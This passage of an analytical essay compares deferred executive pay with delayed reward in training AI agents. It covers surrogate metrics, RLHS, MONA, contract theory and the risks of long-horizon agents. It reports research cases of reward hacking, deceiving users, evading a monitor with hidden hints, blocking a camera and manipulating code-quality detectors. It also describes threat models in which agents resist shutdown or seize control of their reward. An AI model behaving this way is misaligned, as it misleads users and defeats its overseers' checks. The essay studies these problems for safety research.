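The test is a little easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. The index only had to predict the rest. The researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year results. An estimate based on the first quarter alone would have badly understated the programme's effect.

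With six quarters of data, the surrogacy assumption passed its test but the comparability assumption failed, although the mismatch was only about one percentage point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies. A developer would need a similar library for code, which means waiting two years for the results of at least some patches.

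### Surrogates at Netflix and elsewhere

Platforms already use surrogates to make decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares decisions based on early predictions at Netflix with decisions based on results after two months. The two matched about 95% of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% had a significant benefit at two months. These made up 65% of all the changes with such a benefit. The figures imply that only about one change in ten had a significant benefit, so never launching anything would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. Two months is also a short period for measuring long-term effects.

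Choosing between finished products is easier than training a system on a surrogate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training because it involves training a policy to decide which customers a company should target. When the researchers trained the policy on one to six months of revenue, it did not perform detectably better than the company's existing approach. Training on a surrogate index worked better and gave results similar to training on 18 months of actual revenue. But Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison with 18 months of revenue had little statistical power, so it could easily have missed a difference.

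Hidden differences between people can also bias the index. Someone with a lot of free time watches more this week and is more likely to keep subscribing, so watching looks more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this makes predictions too high, and that a change can raise engagement now while lowering retention later. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, standard non-experimental estimates of long-run effects were often biased and sometimes got the direction wrong. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with hidden differences.

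The most relevant problem for an agent is metric gaming, as one participant in the workshop called it. Suppose that users who are active on day 7 have usually been active on day 60 as well. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise activity on day 7, but that activity will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. This is one reason to prefer simple surrogates. Sigerson and colleagues report that an early value of the long-term measure is often hard to improve on as a surrogate, and that people stop trusting an elaborate index when nobody can explain why it changed.

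### Showing raters how things turned out

Many AI systems are trained with people's opinions as the surrogate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Someone who rates shopping advice straight after reading it has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a chatbot's advice. The chatbot advises a customer, who decides what to buy. Another model then simulates the result, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed. The rater compares two such interactions after seeing both outcomes, and training continues as usual.

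Liang and colleagues' main experiment used an imaginary shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three televisions to choose from. Only the chatbot could see the table of features and prices, so the customer had to ask about them. Each encounter was scored by what the customer bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. A large language model played the customers and raters and simulated the outcomes, producing 10,000 comparisons for training.

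When training used immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their true score fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction and the true score both rose when training used simulated hindsight.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half with each, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

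| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

This is strong evidence for a narrow case, in which the outcome was easy to simulate because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences may need more elaborate simulations.

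They also argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. If the simulator isn't given the chatbot's statements, the chatbot can't gain by distorting the simulator's predictions. But this works only because a television's resolution doesn't depend on the conversation. To predict a patch's consequences, a simulator needs the patch as input, so an agent could learn to write patches whose problems the simulator misses.

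After a coding agent patches a project, a developer could have other agents carry out a series of later tasks on it, much as Pan and colleagues did in their maintenance experiment. The first agent's reward could then depend partly on the success of those tasks.

### Rewarding each step on a forecast

Simulation helps only if the developer is measuring the right outcome. If she isn't, a capable agent might find a plan that scores well but does harm, without anyone noticing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this risk with a method developed at Google DeepMind, which keeps later results out of training altogether.

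In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*v*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next situation and *v* is the reward still to come. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces this with

*r*<sub>I</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sub>A</sub>(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and *r*<sub>A</sub> is approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer could be a person, a model trained on people's judgments, or a research team. The overseer can use everything they know about similar work, but must make the forecast before seeing what the action leads to. The training program then adjusts each step using only that step's total.

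This removes the reward for setting up a trick. If an agent has to do something pointless in step one to cheat in step two, it gets no reward in step one for the gain from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues call such plans multi-step reward hacking, and they tested MONA on three examples.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After ordinary training, the agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on a separate set of good tests.

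In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the agent to hint at nationality by describing the same finances in a gloomier tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the agent did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and its performance stayed the same when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

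The third was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released results. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, and after training with MONA, it never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9% of runs.

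Waiting longer also had a drawback in the grid, where cheating became more likely as the researchers increased the number of future steps included in training. A longer window counts more of the harm an action really does, but it also gives the agent time to interfere with how the developer measures that harm.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to play such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. The agent can still improve on its teacher. They prove that it will do at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do from each position. But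 it will normally earn less reward than an agent trained in the ordinary way, and they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

MONA also does not prevent cheating in a single step. In the coding task, the agent could have written code that looked up the expected answers. An agent can also gain reward by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval in the grid from the ideal strategy, which no real overseer has. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent could still do well if it was trained to look a few more steps ahead. But a real overseer's mistakes aren't random, and an agent can learn to exploit the ones that recur.

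Heath replaced the perfect approval with models trained on examples to recognise good behaviour and cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The pilot was also small. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with around a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. It is therefore unclear whether MONA works with an overseer that a developer could build.

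### Hindsight or foresight

The two methods are nearly opposite, since Liang and colleagues want raters to see the outcome and Farquhar and colleagues want it withheld from them.

Farquhar and colleagues support their argument with an experiment. In a variant of the loan task, they based their approval of each summary on the score of the loan decision a fixed model made from it. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that nationality influenced the fixed model's decisions without the model detecting it. The cheating returned even though the agent was still learning from one step at a time.

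Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between the tasks. In the shop, the outcome was a good measure of what customers wanted, and the rater's guess was less reliable. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded discrimination, while the overseer's rule against using nationality was sound. So a developer should use hindsight when she trusts her measure of the outcome more than the overseer's forecast, and foresight otherwise.

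Two years of maintenance costs are probably a better measure of a coding agent's work than a reviewer's first impression, unless the agent can influence the record, for example by closing bug reports without fixing the bugs.

### Value estimates and share prices

A chief executive who sells her shares receives a price based on investors' estimate of future profits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value estimate does the same job for an agent. An agent's training target for one step is that step's reward plus the discounted value estimate, just as a shareholder who sells after a year gets that year's dividend plus the share price. If the estimate is right, the executive and the agent can both take the future into account without waiting for it.

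Both also encourage actions that improve the estimate without improving the later outcome. Stein's manager borrows from next year's earnings because investors treat high earnings as good news. A coding agent could similarly manipulate the index of duplicates and warnings, which put the shortcut's later cost at 9 points. If the agent rewords the four copied blocks just enough to escape the duplicate detector, the predicted cost falls to 3 and the shortcut scores the same as careful work. If it also silences one warning, the shortcut scores half a point better, although its true later cost is still 24.

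Investors eventually notice that the research is missing, but by then the executive has sold their shares. Continuing runs long enough for the later rewards to arrive can also correct a value estimate. In the grid experiment of Pardo and colleagues, that took only a few more steps. Correcting the estimate for a patch takes longer, because someone has to record the problems over many months and then retrain the estimator. Until then, every patch with the same misleading features gets an inflated score, and training makes those features more common.

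Even retraining may not be enough. Suppose half of the patches that look clean are disguised shortcuts, and the estimator can't distinguish them from careful work. It will learn to predict the average later cost of a clean-looking patch, which is 12 points. Careful work then scores 7 − 12 = −5, and the disguised shortcut scores 10 − 12 = −2. The estimate is exactly right on average, but the shortcut still wins by 3 points because both patches lose the same amount. This is Stein's trap again, in which investors correctly allow for borrowing and the honest manager suffers for it. To correct the agent's incentives, the estimate has to capture at least an eighth of the difference in later cost between the two patches.

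Under MONA, nothing the agent does later can change the approval for an earlier step, but the agent can still get a higher estimate by impressing the overseer now. A better-informed overseer would be harder to fool, and Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market, where traders bet on how well a plan will score. But traders care only about predicting the score. In the loan task, they might spot the hint about nationality, realise it would lead to a high score, and bid the price up. Stock markets have the same weakness, since investors will pay more for a company that has found a profitable way to pollute.

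## Where does the comparison between executives and AI agents fail?

An executive already wants money when she signs her contract, so the board only has to tie her pay to the right results. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) sets out the standard economic model. A "principal", such as a board, fixes a payment for each possible outcome. The "agent", such as an executive, then chooses the action with the highest value of *T* − *c*, where *T* is the payment she expects from the action and *c* is the cost of her effort.

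A coding agent in training doesn't have to make that calculation. Suppose it takes a shortcut in 20% of its runs. The shortcut scores well, so the training program adjusts the network, and the agent then takes the shortcut in 25% of its runs. This can happen without the agent expecting or wanting the reward, and the agent receives nothing it can keep.

Pay and reward also affect behavior at different times. An executive can change her plans as soon as the board changes her vesting dates. If a developer decides to score patches after two years, the agent stays the same until the first scores arrive and the training program uses them. Once the developer has released a model and stopped training it, later scores can't change it, and it has no savings or future job for them to affect.

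A promise of reward might influence an AI system much as it influences an executive if the system has learned to pursue high scores. Højmark and colleagues found signs of such learning late in o3's training, when the model increasingly did what it predicted its grader would reward.

### Promising a language model a bonus

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) designs an employment contract for personal AI agents that keep the same memory, mailbox and permissions for months. The agent earns computing credits for results that someone has checked, and wider permissions for a good record. Some credits go into a "tenure reserve", which works much like unvested stock: the agent receives them only if it stays in service through a minimum number of reviews.

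Su calculates how patient the agent must be for the contract to keep it careful. If careful work earns it *H* per task after the cost of effort, and careless work earns a larger amount *L*, its discount factor must be at least

(*L* − *H*)/*L*.

Suppose a checked success pays 10 credits. Careful work costs the agent 3 credits and succeeds 80% of the time, while careless work costs 1 and succeeds 50% of the time. If half of all results are checked, careful work earns an average of 1 credit after costs (*H*) and careless work earns 1.5 (*L*), so a discount factor of 0.33 is enough. If only 40% are checked, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. These thresholds are too low, because the formula assumes that careless work always ends the arrangement and careful work never does. The formula also applies only to an agent that wants credits.

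Su's experiment gives little sign that current models respond to incentives. A small model solved 54 of 60 office tasks with a neutral prompt. When the prompt added that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, it solved 52, a difference well within chance. Su then sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model and allowed a second attempt after a failure, and the total rose to 60. Su treats these changes as part of the incentive system, but a manager who gives the hard jobs to a more able employee would get the same result without motivating anyone.

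The experiment could have missed a moderate effect because most of the small model's failures were on 15 calendar-scheduling tasks, which left little room for improvement on the other tasks. A prompt that promises a model a bonus also gives it little evidence that the bonus is real.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that companies can't readily use equity pay on AI agents without first giving the agents some form of self-interest, and that doing so could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, which is the problem equity pay is supposed to reduce.

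Deferred pay would also be dangerous because an agent with a reserve to collect would have a reason to avoid being shut down. Unvested stock similarly gives an executive a reason not to resign, but boards value it partly for that. Su acknowledges the risk with agents and proposes keeping resets easy and the agent's early permissions narrow. The same problem would arise if AI systems could own property. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses letting them own themselves and sign contracts, which would make deferred pay possible but would also give them more to lose.

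Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence rather than motivation, which fits most of the failures in the coding studies. A bonus wouldn't help an agent that can't plan, but training reward can, because it builds skills as well as inclinations. The timing of a score therefore matters even for an agent with no self-interest.

### Which parts of deferred pay carry over?

When a company defers an executive's pay, it holds back money she wants and waits for better evidence before deciding how much to pay her. A developer training an AI agent can also wait for better evidence before setting the reward, but this doesn't withhold money the agent wants.

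| Executive pay | Nearest counterpart in training or using an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Vesting period, during which she loses her shares if she leaves | None in training, because the agent can't resign |
| Holding period | Scoring the work later |
| Performance condition | Tests that the work must pass to earn any reward |
| Company stock | A reward based on the whole project's results |
| Inside debt | A large penalty for severe failures |
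| Recovering a bonus after misconduct | Retraining the agent or withdrawing its permissions |

An AI developer avoids most of the costs that a company bears when it defers pay. In the earlier example, making an executive wait five years instead of three added 13% to the cost of her deferred pay, because she was less patient than the company. A developer doesn't have to offer a network in training a larger reward to make up for a delay, and there is no risk that the network will leave for a rival.

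But late lessons lose value as newer models replace the old one. The rule that Hoffmann and colleagues derived for the loan officer's bonus also works here if we replace her impatience with this loss of value. For the bonus, the rule gave a wait of just under six years. If faults in code come to light at the same pace as her bad loans, but a lesson loses half its value every year, the best wait is about fourteen months. If the lesson loses half its value every six months, the best wait is about eight months.

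Unlike the loss of a pension, a penalty in training has no upper limit, so a developer can deduct 1,000 points when an agent deletes a customer's database. But the agent learns from the penalty only if it makes that mistake in training, whereas an executive can fear a bankruptcy she has never experienced. If the mistake happens once in 100,000 runs, there may be too few examples to learn from.

### Paying the company behind the agent

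Some recent work that applies contract theory to AI is about companies, which do care about money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a customer who pays a fixed share of the result's value but can't see which model does the work or how much computation it uses. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 to run and produces work worth $10, while a better one costs $3 and produces work worth $15. The provider earns more from the better model only if its share is above 40%.

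*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts under which the customer makes a cheap first check of an answer, then decides whether to inspect it closely. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an example in which the customer wants the provider to use GPT-4o instead of either of two cheaper models. The best contract pays 3 cents for a long answer without further inspection, and 47 cents for a short answer if it compares well with one from another advanced model. The customer does 14% better than under the closest simpler contract. These figures are calculated from data on the models' answers, so they don't show how a real provider would respond.

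Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest that one can also model the AI agent itself as maximising payment minus cost, though they acknowledge that this partly conflates agents with their providers. As evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on complex tasks after two design changes: one let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to medium. Anthropic chose those settings, so the example is consistent with a company saving money but gives no reason to think that the model itself maximises payment minus cost.

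Deferred payment makes more sense for a provider than for its agent. Suppose a provider can save $1,000 on a software project by using a weaker agent, which raises the chance of a serious fault within two years from 10% to 40%. If the customer holds back $2,000 for two years and pays it only if no such fault appears, the weaker agent costs the provider an average of $600 in lost payment, ignoring interest. That is less than the $1,000 saved, so the provider still gains by using it. Holding back $4,000 raises the average loss to $1,200, which is more than the saving. The provider then has a reason to choose, train and supervise its agents with later faults in mind.

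The best party to hold responsible for a fault is whoever could have prevented it. The developer controls how the agent learns, while the business using the agent decides what it can change and who reviews its work. Even a good contract may fail if the provider's executives sell their shares before the two years it covers are up. A customer who wants a provider to plan for the long term may therefore need to ask how the provider pays its executives.

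### What the reward leaves out

Another part of economics, the theory of incomplete contracts, applies to AI without assuming that an agent wants to be paid. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare training rewards with contracts that fail to cover every situation. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people bring their own goals to a contract, while a designer chooses an AI system's reward. But if that reward differs from what the designer wants, the system and the designer can still conflict.

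People fill gaps in their contracts in ways that an agent trained on a narrow reward may not. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because she expects to pay for it, lose work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. Similarly, if a coding agent's reward depends only on today's tests, it gives the agent no reason to make the code easy to maintain later. Language models may handle such gaps better than the robot because they have learned a lot about good practice from human writing. Even so, GPT-5.5 could write much tidier code when asked than it did by default.

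Economists sometimes recommend weaker incentives when an employer can measure only part of a job. A school might pay a teacher a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, so that she doesn't neglect creative problem-solving to teach to the test. A fixed salary works because the teacher has other reasons to teach well. But if a training program gives every run the same reward, it doesn't reinforce any run over another, and the agent keeps the habits its earlier training gave it. Giving less weight to test results is therefore useful only if those habits are good.

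Another remedy is to sell the business to the executive, so that she bears all the consequences of her decisions. The AI equivalent is to reward the system for more of what its owner cares about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a developer might reward a photo-tagging system for the social network's growth and advertising revenue, as well as for tagging photos. This resembles paying an executive in stock. The broader reward covers more of the consequences of the system's decisions than a reward for tagging alone, but many of those consequences arrive late and have other causes as well.

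Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put the teacher's problem into a formula for AI. Suppose the designer gives some quality a weight of *w*, and the score gives it a weight of *r*. The agent then acts as if the weight were

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*,

where λ is how strongly the score, rather than the designer's real aim, drives its behaviour. If the score doesn't measure the quality at all, *r* is zero.

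Suppose a designer values passing tests and easy maintenance equally, and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent with 100 units of effort should then split them evenly. If the score measures only the tests, with *r* = *w* = 1 for tests and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on tests and 20 on maintenance. The designer gets about 5% less value than from an even split.

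This result requires only that the agent behave as if it had these weights. Su's patience formula, by contrast, fails if the agent doesn't care about credits, and the pricing results hold only if the provider cares about profit. Wang and Huang go too far in calling the distortion inevitable, because their model assumes that scores pull behaviour away from the designer's aim and that effort on one quality doesn't improve another. An agent that writes clear code may also pass more tests.

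### Why some researchers fear long horizons

Boards usually want executives to give more weight to the distant future, but giving it more weight can be dangerous in an AI agent. Suppose an agent running an online shop could take control of the system that records its sales, which would lower its score by 70 points now and raise it by 1 point a day afterwards. An agent that maximises its score over the next month would leave the system alone, but one that maximises it over the next year would take control. A ten-year research programme is worthwhile to a patient executive for the same reason, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

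*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that a sufficiently capable agent trained to maximise long-term reward could do best by acquiring resources and taking control of the reward itself. People who might withhold its reward would be an obstacle, so the threat of withholding, which makes deferred pay work on an executive, could give an AI agent a reason to escape human control.

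Cohen and colleagues extend the concern to long-term planning agents in general. They think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable systems, since an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. They would therefore ban developers from building such systems and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

A chief executive can abuse her power, but she works through employees who may refuse her orders, and she can't copy herself. Her board can dismiss her, and courts can punish her. An AI agent with enough access might escape all of these limits.

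The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) argues that Cohen and colleagues misunderstand reinforcement learning, because rewards make some responses more likely but the system doesn't have to value the rewards themselves. This is a good objection to assuming that every trained agent seeks reward, but some may still learn to, as o3 may have done. The broader concern also remains, because control over resources would help an agent pursue almost any long-term goal.

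Other proposals would regulate properties that are easier to observe than an agent's planning horizon. *Position* (2025) argues for rules based on the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes hard limits on how agentic a system can be. Either approach would also restrict some harmless agents, since an agent can work through a long list of routine jobs without any long-term goal.

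### Does useful work require long-term goals?

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that a system can't do well at difficult long tasks unless it keeps returning to its target when something gets in the way. Such a system wants to reach its target in a behavioural sense, whether or not it feels anything. If that is right, banning capable long-term planners would rule out much of the work people most want AI to do.

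But wanting to finish a two-week job is different from wanting influence after it ends. Carlsmith argues that short-term systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and drafting papers for people to check. They could also help with longer projects one step at a time, as in his billion-dollar example. He notes that if the overseer misjudges a step, the likely result is a plan that looks good but doesn't work, rather than a plan to take power.

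Carlsmith acknowledges that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, that developers may not be able to keep a system's goals short-term, and that someone could fairly easily turn a capable short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. He also acknowledges that systems that need approval at every step may be less competitive than long-term planners. A developer that gives up long-term planners on its own could lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to prefer a rule that applies to every developer.
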